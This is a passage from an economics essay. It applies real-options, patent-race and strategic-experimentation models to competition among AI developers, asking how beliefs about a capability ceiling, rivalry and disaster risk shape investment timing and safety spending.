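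The firms may instead both delay, and for longer than a firm with no rival would. Once one firm starts research, its rival could lose the patent while it waits. Waiting is then worth less to the rival, so it may start soon afterwards. The first firm would have a short lead followed by an expensive race. If both firms foresee this, both may hold back. Weeds compares them to distance runners who stay together at a moderate pace until somebody tries to break away near the end.

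Applying Weeds's formulas to invented numbers shows how much these outcomes can differ. Starting research costs 100, the interest rate is 5%, the patent's value has no expected growth, and each active firm has a hazard rate of 20% a year. A firm alone in the field would break even at a patent value of 125. The table shows the patent values at which research starts.

| Who decides | Volatility 20% | Volatility 60% |
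|---|---|---|
| One firm, no rival | 233 | 677 |
| Two rivals, preemption | 131, then 298 | 193, then 513 |
| Two rivals, joint delay | not an equilibrium | 1,218 for both |
| One owner with two research teams | 233, then 1,491 | 717, then 2,567 |

At 20% volatility, the threat of preemption lowers the level at which the first firm starts from 233 to 131, barely above break-even. Both firms would be better off waiting together, but they can't sustain the delay because at some point before the joint start, a firm would do better by starting alone. At 60% volatility, there is no such point, so joint delay is stable.

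Preemption is also an equilibrium at 60%. The same two firms, with the same costs and information, might start at 193 or at 1,218, depending on what each expects the other to do. Weeds argues that they would settle on joint delay, since both prefer it, and calls starting early purely out of fear "somewhat irrational". That seems optimistic for AI, where rivals may not trust each other enough to wait, as in Abraham and colleagues' coordination game.

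Joint delay becomes more likely as volatility or the interest rate rises, or as the hazard rate falls. For AI, this means that two beliefs often held together support opposite predictions. Uncertainty about the value of advanced AI is a reason to expect firms to wait, but if a company could build it within a year or two of trying, there is reason to expect preemption, because the hazard rate is high and a short lead could decide the outcome. As the hazard rate becomes very large, waiting loses its value for both firms, and they return to the ordinary rule of investing at break-even.

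Joint delay isn't ideal for the firms either. A single owner of both research teams would start one at 717 and the other at 2,567, whereas the rivals both start at 1,218. A long quiet period among AI companies could therefore end with all of them suddenly increasing their spending, even without a dramatic change in the technology.

Waiting is harder to sustain in other option games. In Steven Grenadier's 1996 model of property developers, as Weeds summarizes it, developers invest jointly only if demand starts high enough, and even then they may not build at the best time. In his 2002 model, competition among several firms removes most of the value of waiting and leads them to invest close to the break-even point. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, credits Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort's 2003 work, along with Weeds's, with formalizing the conflict between winning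 a monopoly prize and avoiding the cost of a failed technology. Weeds's result that the leader and the follower do equally well holds only for two firms. Several companies are competing at the frontier of AI, so the two-firm case probably makes joint delay look easier than it is.

### How well the theory fits AI

The value of waiting depends on the investment being hard to reverse. McDonald and Siegel note that waiting would have no value if an investor could always get the full cost back.

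A company cannot recover the electricity or researchers' time that went into a failed training run, but it can rent out a data centre, sell it, or use it to run existing models for customers. Suppose these uses raise the low-ceiling payoff in the two-state example from 40 to 80. Investing now is then worth 68 and waiting is worth 72.7, so a 7% chance of losing the prize by waiting is enough to make the company invest at once. If the low-ceiling payoff is above about 88, the company should invest now even without a rival. Reusable hardware therefore makes racing more likely, because a company loses less if it is wrong about the ceiling.

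But the resale value is likely to be lowest when the company most needs to sell. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992), a chemical plant that proves a bad investment for one company is probably just as bad for others in the industry, so selling it recovers little. Similarly, a low ceiling would hit every AI company, and many of them might try to sell their chips at once. A company that failed only because its researchers were worse than a rival's could sell its chips to that rival at a good price. Pindyck's 1990 paper also points out that even new computers tend to resell for well below their purchase price. So the resale value of 80 in the last example may be too high if the ceiling is low, although demand for existing models would give the price some support.

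A company's decision may also do irreversible harm to other people. McDonald and Siegel introduce their problem with a canal through the Everglades, the wetlands of southern Florida. If the government postpones the canal, it can still build it later, but it can't restore the ecology after building it. Publishing a dangerous AI model would be similar, because nobody can recall every copy. The company could still sell its data centre, so the decision might be fairly reversible for its shareholders but irreversible for everyone else. Society would then have more reason to wait than the company does. The option games above leave out this wider harm, because the most a firm can lose in them is what it spent. Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) add a disaster that harms every competitor.

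AI companies also spend in stages. They can build part of a site, or train a smaller model, before they commit to the rest. Whether this makes them bolder depends on where new information comes from. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1987) studies a project that takes time to build while the value of the finished project keeps changing. Even with moderate uncertainty, an investor who follows the ordinary net-present-value rule may greatly overinvest, and uncertainty reduces spending even more when the investor can stop between stages.

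Pindyck's 1992 paper reaches nearly the opposite result for a project whose *cost* is uncertain and can be discovered only by building. The first stage costs $1. There is a 50% chance that this completes the project and a 50% chance that it needs another $4, and the finished project is worth $2.80. The expected cost is $3, so the project as a whole looks like a loss. But the investor can spend the first dollar and walk away if the bad news comes, which is worth

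−1 + 0.5 × 2.80 = 0.40

Waiting would achieve nothing here, because only building provides new information. Pindyck contrasts this with uncertainty about material prices, which change whether or not the investor is building. If a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today and is equally likely to cost $2 or $4 next period, then with no interest, investing now is worth $0.20 and waiting is worth $0.60.

An AI company faces both kinds of uncertainty at once. It can learn about chip prices, electricity and customers' willingness to pay by waiting. The ceiling is more like the unknown cost of Pindyck's project, because somebody probably has to train a larger model to find out how good it is. A company might still learn by waiting if a rival trains that model and the results become public, but then the option value of waiting depends on the rival not waiting.

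This weakens one argument for a joint pause. If every company stopped its large training runs to learn where the ceiling is, small experiments might teach them something, but the question would remain largely open. They could learn how to make the systems safer during a pause, and the option value of pausing together would have to come mostly from that.

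## Patent races in which the goal may be impossible

Companies learn about the ceiling partly by racing towards it. Economists have studied this kind of learning in models of *patent races*, in which several firms work on the same invention and the first to succeed takes the prize. In the early models, every firm knows the invention is possible, but in later ones a firm can spend years on research and begin to suspect that it isn't.

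### Effort when success is possible

In the basic model, by Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each of several identical firms makes one payment at the start, which buys it a hazard rate of success. A larger payment buys a higher rate, with diminishing returns beyond some point. Let h be a firm's own hazard rate, a the sum of its rivals' rates, r the interest rate, x the payment and V the value of the prize on the day of discovery. The firm wins with probability h/(a + h), and its expected profit is

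Vh/(a + h + r) − x

Lee and Wilde (1980), in their reformulation of *Market Structure and Innovation*, made x a yearly cost that the firm pays until somebody succeeds. Leaving aside any fixed cost of entry, its expected profit is then

(Vh − x)/(a + h + r)

This small change reverses one of Loury's main results. In the invented example below, the prize is 10, the interest rate is 10% and a hazard rate of h costs 5h², paid either once or every year.

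| Number of firms | One payment: each firm's hazard rate | One payment: average wait | Yearly cost: each firm's hazard rate | Yearly cost: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 years | 0.70 | 0.7 years |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.6 years | 0.86 | 0.3 years |

If each firm pays once, it spends less when it has more rivals, because it is less likely to win its money back. The invention still arrives sooner, since more firms are looking for it. If firms pay every year instead, more rivals lead each firm to spend more, because going slowly is riskier and a firm that loses the race stops paying.

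AI companies pay in both ways. A data centre is mostly an upfront cost, while salaries and rented computing power are yearly costs, so these models don't settle whether one more competitor makes the others race harder. In both kinds of model, a larger prize makes each firm race harder. Doubling the prize to 20 in the two-firm case with yearly costs raises each firm's hazard rate from 0.70 to 1.36. Loury also found that, for a given number of firms, each invests more than would be best for society, because it ignores how its own effort lowers its rivals' chances of winning.

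### When a laggard gives up

In both models, a firm's chance of success today depends only on its current research spending, so no firm can be ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) instead let that chance rise with the firm's experience. They assumed that the patent would repay one firm's research, but not the research of two firms that both stayed in the race to the end.

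Under those assumptions, a firm with even a tiny head start faces no competition. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make staying worthwhile even against a rival. The leader would then stay, and the follower would lose money by continuing. The follower foresees this and drops out at the beginning, even though it might have made the discovery first by luck.

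The result changes if the firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the final one. A follower can then jump ahead by making the preliminary invention first, and the chance of doing so may be enough to keep it in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a follower can also stay in the race if the leader sees the follower's progress only after a delay.

In Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) adds chance to the race. In that model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both make more effort as the gap closes. If AI companies behaved the same way, they would race hardest when they were nearly level and less hard when one had a large lead.

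But a firm that falls behind doesn't always cut its research spending. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm's accumulated knowledge keeps raising its chance of success. The leader can then spend less and rely on its past research, while the follower spends more to catch up. This seems to describe AI at least as well, since a company's earlier work on data, software and training methods goes into its next model.

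### How belief falls without success

All these firms know that success is possible. Suppose instead that the goal is a certain level of AI capability, which may or may not lie below the ceiling. The ceiling belief, q, is the probability that the goal is possible. If it is possible, each of n firms has a hazard rate of h, and the chance that all of them fail for t years is e^(−nht). If it is impossible, they are certain to fail. By Bayes's rule, the odds on success being possible therefore shrink by that factor:

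q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × e^(−nht)

Here q₀ is the initial belief that the goal is possible. If it is 0.7, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. If two firms, each with a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, then work for two years without success, the odds are multiplied by e^(−2), or 0.135. They fall to 0.32, which corresponds to a belief of about 0.24.

Now let the prize be 10 and the running cost 2 a year for each firm. Trying for another year is worth roughly 0.5 × q × 10, or 5q, so a firm that looks only at the present quits when q falls to 0.4. This takes about 1.25 years if two firms are trying and 2.5 years if only one is. In a race for a single prize, this short-sighted rule is also the best one. Until somebody succeeds and ends the race, q can only fall, so a firm can't gain by continuing once q is below 0.4.

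Belief falls faster when the firms expected to succeed sooner. If each had a hazard rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5, two years of failure would lower a belief of 0.7 only to 0.61. Someone who expected a breakthrough within two years should therefore lose far more confidence after two years of failure than someone who expected to wait ten. This makes it hard to refute the view that advanced AI is possible but distant.

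Firms may also start with different beliefs, and the most optimistic one then decides how long the research lasts. If one of the two firms in the example starts with a belief of 0.9 and does not change its mind when the other quits, it carries on alone for another 2.7 years.

The firms in this example either do research at a fixed rate or stop. In Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, firms can also choose how much to invest. They invest less as they grow more pessimistic about whether the goal is possible, and may eventually leave the race. An extra rival makes each firm invest more at any given level of pessimism, but the added research also makes firms pessimistic faster if no one succeeds, so the rival's overall effect on investment changes over time.

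Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* gives an exact formula for a similar race. A firm's effort equals the effort it would make if it knew success was possible, multiplied by its current belief that success is possible. Suppose that, with no doubt about feasibility, each firm in a two-firm race would choose a hazard rate of 0.5 a year. With no discounting, the formula gives a rate of 0.64 for each firm in a four-firm race. If belief starts at 0.7, each firm's rate begins at 0.35 with two firms and 0.45 with four. The four-firm rate falls below the two-firm rate after about eight months, and by the end of a year the rates are 0.28 with two firms and 0.24 with four.

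A crowded race is therefore more intense at first and fades sooner if it produces nothing. Hussain's example is cold fusion. In 1989 two scientists in Utah, hurrying to beat a rival team, announced that they had produced energy by fusion at room temperature. Many laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, most failed, and research dwindled until only a few believers continued it.

### Letting somebody else pay for the experiment

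In a winner-takes-all race, a firm gains nothing by leaving the research to its rival, because the rival would take the whole prize. The incentives change if one firm's success shows the others what works and leaves them free to use it. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies that case with a game named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".

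In Keller and colleagues' model, each player divides its effort between a safe arm, which pays a steady income, and a risky arm, which either pays large sums at random times or never pays. The risky arm is either good for all players or bad for all of them, and they see each other's efforts and results. The paper gives the example of oil companies that can drill in an established field or explore a new one. A first discovery would bring all the companies to the new field.

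The numbers from the race above fit this game with one change. The safe arm pays 2 a year. A good risky arm pays sums of 10 at a hazard rate of 0.5, so on average it pays 5 a year, and it goes on paying. A short-sighted player still gives up on it at a belief of 0.4. A patient player continues for longer, because discovering that the arm is good would bring many prizes. If n players shared all costs and gains, they would do best to stop at a belief of

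rs/((r + nh)(g − s) + rs)

where s is the safe income and g is the average income from a good risky arm. At an interest rate of 10%, one player should stop at 0.10 and two cooperating players at 0.057. From a starting belief of 0.7, this means 6.1 years of work for the single player and 7.3 years in total for the pair. The pair should do more because both benefit from what they learn.

Two self-interested players do no more work in total than one player would alone, and neither would ten. In the symmetric equilibrium, both players make a full effort until their belief that the goal is possible falls to about 0.31, and then each starts to leave some of the work to the other. At a belief of 0.2, each puts only 14% of its effort into the risky arm. They would stop at 0.10, as a single player would, but they take far longer to get near it.

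The players can do somewhat better by taking turns. Keller and colleagues show that if the players keep swapping roles and do less work each time, their total work can come close to the ideal amount, though they still do it too slowly.

AI falls between the patent race and the slot machine because the first company to find a method wins customers and prestige but seldom keeps the method to itself for long. Reasoning models, for example, spread from OpenAI to the Chinese company DeepSeek. How much a company races to test the ceiling depends on the *first-mover advantage*, the difference between what the winner and the loser get. If a company can copy a successful method cheaply and lose few customers in the meantime, it would rather let a competitor pay for the first expensive training run. A company that expects the winner to keep its lead permanently can't risk waiting, even if it is equally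 unsure about the ceiling.

### When a rival's success is good news

A rival's breakthrough can both discourage a company and encourage it. In Choi (1991), *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, firms work towards an invention in stages without knowing how hard it will be. When one firm completes an early stage, the other falls behind and becomes less likely to win, but it also learns that the project may be easier than it feared.

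When a rival completes a stage first, a firm falls behind but learns that the stage is possible. A simple example shows when the good news is the stronger effect. Two firms must complete two stages, and only the first may be impossible. Each firm completes a possible stage at a hazard rate of 0.5. The example ignores costs and assumes that neither firm quits. While both are on the first stage, each has a q/2 chance of winning, where q is the current probability that the stage is possible. Once one firm succeeds, the other has a one-half chance of catching up before the leader finishes, and then a one-half chance of winning, or one quarter overall. The leader's success therefore improves the other firm's chance of winning if q was below one half.

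If the laggard's belief was 0.7 before its rival's success, its chance of winning falls from 35% to 25%. If its belief was 0.3, its chance rises from 15% to 25%, even though it is now behind. A rival's success therefore discourages a laggard that was confident and encourages one that was close to giving up. After a long period of disappointing results, a breakthrough at one AI company could restart research at all the others.

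Another kind of encouragement appears when one success does not settle whether a method is good. In Keller and Rady (2009), *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*, even a poor method occasionally pays off, so players keep learning after the first success. A player may then experiment even when it is pessimistic enough that it would stop if it were alone, because a good result would persuade the others to experiment too, and it would learn from their results. This effect is absent from the 2005 game because the first success there removes all uncertainty about the method. AI results are rarely that conclusive. An impressive new model might owe its success to a lasting improvement in method or to a one-off gain, and other companies' attempts to build on it help its maker find out which.

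### Announcing a breakthrough or hiding it

A firm learns from a rival's success only if it hears about that success. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models firms that can keep their successes secret. Two firms again face a first stage that may be impossible, and each pays a running cost while it works on it. A firm that solves the first stage can announce the solution, which earns it a first prize but lets its rival use the solution too. It can also keep the solution secret and start on the second stage alone, but it may then have to split the first prize if its rival also solves the first stage. A firm can quit at any time, but it can't come back, and its rival doesn't see it quit.

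The game has only one symmetric equilibrium. A firm that succeeds early announces its success, one that succeeds later keeps it secret, and one that has not succeeded by a certain date quits. Early on, the rival has plenty of time to find the solution itself, so the successful firm takes the first prize while it is sure of getting all of it. Near the quitting date, the rival will probably soon quit if it hears nothing, whereas an announcement would give it the solution and keep it in the race.

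In Choi's model, firms can't hide a success, so their rivals learn that the first stage is possible. If firms can hide it, this good news may never reach the firms it would affect most. Silence also becomes harder to interpret, because a quiet rival may have failed or may have succeeded and moved on. Firms therefore lose confidence in the first stage more slowly than they would if their rivals announced everything.

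Song and Zhao find that two competing firms can be less likely to succeed than one firm alone. In their numerical example, the firms initially believe there is a 0.8 probability that the first stage is possible. The first stage has a hazard rate of 1 if it is possible, and the second has a rate of 0.5. The two prizes are worth 1 and 0.2. The table shows how long firms search before giving up and the chance that a firm solves the first stage by then.

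| Running cost | Who searches | Total search time | Chance of solving the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | One firm | 0.693 | 40.0% |
| 0.8 | Two rivals | 0.588 | 35.6% |
| 0.2 | One firm | 2.996 | 76.0% |
| 0.2 | Two rivals | 3.074 | 76.3% |

When research is expensive, each rival worries that the other has already solved the stage and is keeping quiet. In that case, its own success would bring only half of the prizes, which wouldn't cover the cost. It therefore quits while it still thinks the stage is quite likely to be possible. A single firm doesn't have this worry. When research is cheap, uncertainty about the rival has the opposite effect. A firm can't be sure that its rival has failed, so it stays hopeful slightly longer. The effect reverses when the running cost equals the hazard rate multiplied by half of the combined prizes, which is 0.6 in this example.

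Song and Zhao suggest that a defence ministry with a vital but uncertain project might do better to give it to one firm. That advice holds only if time is ignored, since the two rivals finish their search in 0.29 units of time and the single firm takes 0.69. In the low-cost case, competition saves about half the time without lowering the chance of success. Their measure also counts every success as a benefit to society. If the goal were a dangerous AI system that nobody yet knew how to control, a lower chance of reaching it might be a point in favour of competition.

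### How AI differs from a patent race

A patent race has one goal, and the firms see only failure until one of them reaches it. An AI company releases several models a year, most of them somewhat better than the last, so it sees both progress and disappointment. Firms in the patent-race models also know how fast they would succeed if success were possible, whereas AI companies don't. Nor can AI companies easily tell whether they are slowly approaching a high ceiling or have nearly reached a low one.

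The AI capability ceiling could also be at any of several levels, whereas a patentable invention is either possible or not. Suppose that there are four levels, that the ceiling is equally likely to be at each, and that only systems at the fourth would be transformative and dangerous. When a company reaches the second level, it rules out a ceiling at the first, and the probability that the fourth is possible rises from 25% to 33%. In Choi's two-stage example, a single success raised the probability that the uncertain stage was possible to 100%. Now suppose that two companies, each with a hazard rate of 0.5 per year for reaching the third level if it is possible, try for two years and fail. The probability that the fourth level is possible falls to about 11%. Belief about the ceiling can therefore rise and fall many times, and a company that quits after a period of failure may have reason to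 return, whereas Song and Zhao's firms can't return once they quit.

Perhaps the most important difference is that AI companies earn money during the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm earns profits throughout, which grow as its own technology improves and shrink as its rival's does. A firm that stops developing still earns from what it has already built. Losing is therefore less damaging than in a patent race, but a company that stops developing loses customers even if nobody ever reaches the final goal.

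This revenue can keep companies racing after they stop believing the ceiling is high. In the earlier example, each firm paid 2 a year for a chance at a prize of 10 and quit when its belief that the goal was possible fell to 0.4. Suppose the research also improves the firm's current products and brings in an extra 1 a year. This halves the net cost, so each firm continues until its belief falls to 0.2, and two firms race for 2.2 years without reaching the goal instead of 1.25. If the extra revenue is 2 a year or more, neither firm quits, however low its belief falls.

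## How the expected prize changes the pressure to cut safety

Revenue can keep a company racing even when it doubts that the ceiling is high. How much safety it gives up depends on what it would gain by being first and what it would lose in a disaster, and a higher ceiling probably raises both.

The two-country model of Abraham and colleagues gives a way to compare them. As before, A is the winner's payoff, B the loser's, c the cost to both if either accelerates, and x a careful country's chance of beating one that accelerates. Country 1's expected payoffs are:

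| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country 1: accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 loses c whatever it does, so it always gains by accelerating too. Accelerating is therefore *dominant*, meaning better whatever the rival does, if it also pays against a careful rival, which requires

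(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Accelerating gains a country, on average, only part of the first-mover advantage, A − B. If x is 0.3, a country that accelerates against a careful rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, so its expected gain is a fifth of the advantage.

### When a high ceiling raises both the prize and the danger

A − B could be very large if the capability ceiling is high. A RAND report on "decisive economic advantage" describes how capability, deployment and reinvestment could reinforce one another until an early lead in AGI becomes lasting dominance.

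Abraham and colleagues don't connect A, B and c to beliefs about the ceiling. The extension here does, using invented numbers. Suppose the first-mover advantage is 100 if the ceiling is high and 10 if it is low, and that accelerating costs both countries 30 if the ceiling is high and nothing if it is low. With x at 0.3 and a ceiling belief of q, the expected gain from accelerating is

0.2 × (100q + 10(1 − q)) = 2 + 18q

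and the expected cost is 30q. Accelerating is dominant only if q is below 1/6. So the country that doubts the ceiling is the one that is certain to race. It is competing for a small prize and sees little danger in doing so, which is fine if it is right about the ceiling.

Suppose the loss under a high ceiling is 10 instead of 30. The gain from accelerating, 2 + 18q, is then larger than the expected loss, 10q, at every q, so accelerating is always dominant. The temptation to accelerate also grows with confidence in a high ceiling. The table shows the net gain from accelerating against a careful rival.

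| Ceiling belief (q) | High-ceiling cost of 10 | High-ceiling cost of 19 | High-ceiling cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 | −4 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | −10 |

In general, let G be the first-mover advantage and use the subscripts H and L for a high and a low ceiling. The net gain is

q × [(0.5 − x)G_H − c_H] + (1 − q) × [(0.5 − x)G_L − c_L]

This is a straight line in q. It slopes upwards, so that confidence in a high ceiling encourages racing, if

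(0.5 − x)(G_H − G_L) > c_H − c_L

In the example the left side is 18. A high-ceiling cost above 18 makes confidence discourage racing, but the cost has to be above 20 before even complete confidence can change the decision. (If a low ceiling brought no prize at all, q would drop out, as it did when a low ceiling meant that AGI never arrived.)

The result also depends on how much accelerating helps. If x is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the gain from accelerating doubles to 4 + 36q, which exceeds even a loss of 30q at every value of q. Two governments could therefore agree about the ceiling, the prize and the danger but still choose differently because one thinks safety work hardly slows a project down.

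In the example with a loss of 30, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when q is above 1/6, but so is racing. Country 1 should hold back only if the probability it assigns to Country 2 holding back exceeds the expected gain from accelerating divided by the expected loss, or (2 + 18q)/(30q). That threshold is 87% when q is 0.25, 73% when q is 0.5, and still 67% when both countries are certain that the ceiling is high (q = 1).

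This depends on the assumption, which Abraham and colleagues list among their model's limits, that a second accelerating country adds no danger. If the added danger outweighed the 20 points a country gains by accelerating under a high ceiling, a country certain of that ceiling would do better to stay careful even if its rival accelerated.

Countries may also disagree about q. Suppose Country 1 puts it at 0.5 and Country 2 at 0.1. Accelerating is dominant for Country 2. Country 1 would have preferred mutual restraint, but it gains by accelerating too if Country 2 does. The country least worried about a high ceiling therefore sets the pace, whereas in a patent race the most optimistic firm determines how long the research lasts. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds a similar result for players whose risky activity would threaten everyone if it passed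 an unknown threshold. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to superintelligence, using a model in which states either pause or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, and certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages racing. But greater uncertainty in the model also makes the winner harder to predict, so it may reduce racing partly because speed matters less, as it does when x is higher.

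### When the goal is far away

Someone who expects AGI to take decades might think there is less reason to hurry. In the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model, that depends on who earns more in the meantime. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C what each country earns in such a round when both are careful, and F what a country earns by accelerating alone. If each country chooses one pace and keeps to it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

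((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

A long wait helps if C is larger than F, as in the first example of this game, but if F is larger, it can lead players to abandon restraint they would have kept in a short race.

If two rivals are certain of a high ceiling and the cost is 30, as in the earlier example, accelerating against a careful rival loses 10 points when AGI arrives. Suppose accelerating also earns 2 extra points per round until then. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, the extra points last one round on average, which doesn't make up for losing 10. At 10%, they last nine rounds on average and add up to 18 points, so each rival would rather accelerate.

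A plateau could therefore turn a race for AGI into competition for market share. It would probably also lower q, which weakens the fear of disaster. At a q of 0.25, accelerating loses only 1 point when AGI arrives, and a single round of extra earnings makes up for it. F seems more likely to exceed C for AI companies, since customers tend to move to the better model. But F may not exceed C if a hasty release causes accidents, because the company may face lawsuits and lose the customers who care most about reliability.

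Retaliation can rescue restraint even when F is larger. Suppose both sides stay careful until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If D is what each earns in a round when both accelerate, restraint holds when

c + (p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

If C is 5, F is 7 and D is 4, and AGI is still nine rounds away on average, the left side is 39 and the right side is 4.7, so neither rival accelerates. The threat of a fight for customers works because the fight would leave both worse off, and it works better the longer they expect the fight to last. If D were larger than C, which could happen if faster progress brought in new customers for everyone, the threat would fail when the wait for AGI was long enough. The threat also requires rivals to notice when one of them speeds up.

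*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies the same question in a simulated population of players who copy whoever does better. Reaching the goal takes W rounds of careful work and wins a prize B, and each round also brings a benefit b. A reckless player moves s times as fast but has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The goal counts as near when B/W is much larger than b. In the simulations, B is 10,000 and b is 4, so the prize is worth 100 per round in a race of 100 rounds and 0.01 per round in a race of a million.

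When the goal is near, b hardly matters, so we can calculate the payoffs from the prize alone. If B/W is 1 and s is 1.5, two careful players share the prize and average 0.5 a round each. A reckless player facing a careful one wins the whole prize sooner and averages 1.5(1 − p_r), while two reckless players average 0.75(1 − p_r) each. If p_r is 0.6, a reckless player earns 0.6 instead of 0.5 against a careful rival, and 0.3 instead of nothing against a reckless one. Both players therefore end up reckless and earn 0.3 each, less than the 0.5 they would earn if both were careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

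Han and colleagues find that careful play is better for the players as a group when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 here, but that it spreads through the population only when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. Regulation would help between these two values. Below 0.33, the players are better off being reckless, which Han and colleagues call the innovation zone. Their measure of welfare counts only the players' own benefits, so the name is more reassuring than it should be for a technology that might harm everyone else.

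When the goal is distant, careful players do better at the same p_r of 0.6. Speed then brings only a larger share of the small benefit in each round, and a player loses far more than that in a setback. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, the setbacks make C larger than F. If setbacks are rare and nobody detects cheating, recklessness spreads in Han and colleagues' long races too. So a distant goal favours safety only if carelessness hurts players before anyone reaches it.

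### The prize compared with what a disaster destroys

So far each player has had two choices, careful or fast. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each of n teams choose any safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly from between 0 and µ, so a larger µ makes capability matter more relative to cutting safety.

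Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team reduces its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ for each unit of safety it gives up. Winning in place of a rival is worth se. Against that, the team has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI would then be less safe. The two effects balance at

s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With a µ of 1 and an e of 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving e removes the danger for two teams and cuts it to 60% for five. More information about capabilities generally makes matters worse.

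Enmity, e, is the first-mover advantage, A − B, divided by the difference in value between winning and a disaster. If A is 100, B is 20 and a disaster is worth 0, e is 0.8, and two teams with a µ of 1 run a 37.5% risk of disaster. If a disaster is worth −100 instead, e is 0.4 and both teams choose full safety. Multiplying all these values by ten doesn't change e or the risk. In this model, a higher ceiling makes teams less careful only if it raises the first-mover advantage proportionally more than the difference between winning and a disaster.

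Something similar holds in Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three AI companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research during a dangerous period in which AI speeds up its own development. A catastrophe at any of them destroys everything all of them own. Gan works out a *hurdle*, the reduction in cumulative hazard that a company demands before it will accept another month's delay. With N companies it is

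Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value at the end. With an r of 0.25%, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points and the harm each company ignores because it falls on the others for 0.5. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. A single rule for all three companies would have a hurdle of only 0.25%.

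| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Baseline race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Head start matters twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These are scenario figures, and Gan chose κ so that the companies would spend 50% on research. That choice largely guarantees that the contest explains most of the hurdle. The share of the extra risk that the contest explains depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, about 91% of the gap between the baseline race and the single rule disappears. If Gan first makes each company count the harm its own research does to the others, the contest accounts for only 39% of the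 gap.

Because π is the prize's share of the industry's value, a ceiling that doubled both the prize and the value of every company would not change the hurdle. If the prize became three-quarters of the industry's value instead of half, the hurdle would rise to 12% a month. Abraham and colleagues' c, by contrast, stays fixed when the prize grows, so in their model a larger prize always strengthens the temptation to cut safety. Gan's assumption seems more realistic for a disaster that would wipe out the companies, and Abraham and colleagues' for one that would do limited damage and leave the winner in business.

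### More rivals and more computing power

The number of rivals can matter as much as the prize. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the firms race even though each expects to be worse off once AGI arrives.

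An invented example shows how that can happen. Four companies are equally likely to build AGI first. There is a 40% chance that it causes a disaster, which costs each of them 100, and otherwise the winner gets 100. Each company can expect

0.25 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = −25

A company that drops out while the danger stays the same can expect −40, because it still faces the risk of disaster but has no chance of the prize. All four would be better off if nobody built AGI, but none gains by leaving. In an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda says companies behave this way "because other firms are racing." Her co-author Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies in this position may sincerely want rules that bind the whole industry. A company's heavy spending on AI is therefore not good evidence that its public warnings about AI are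 insincere.

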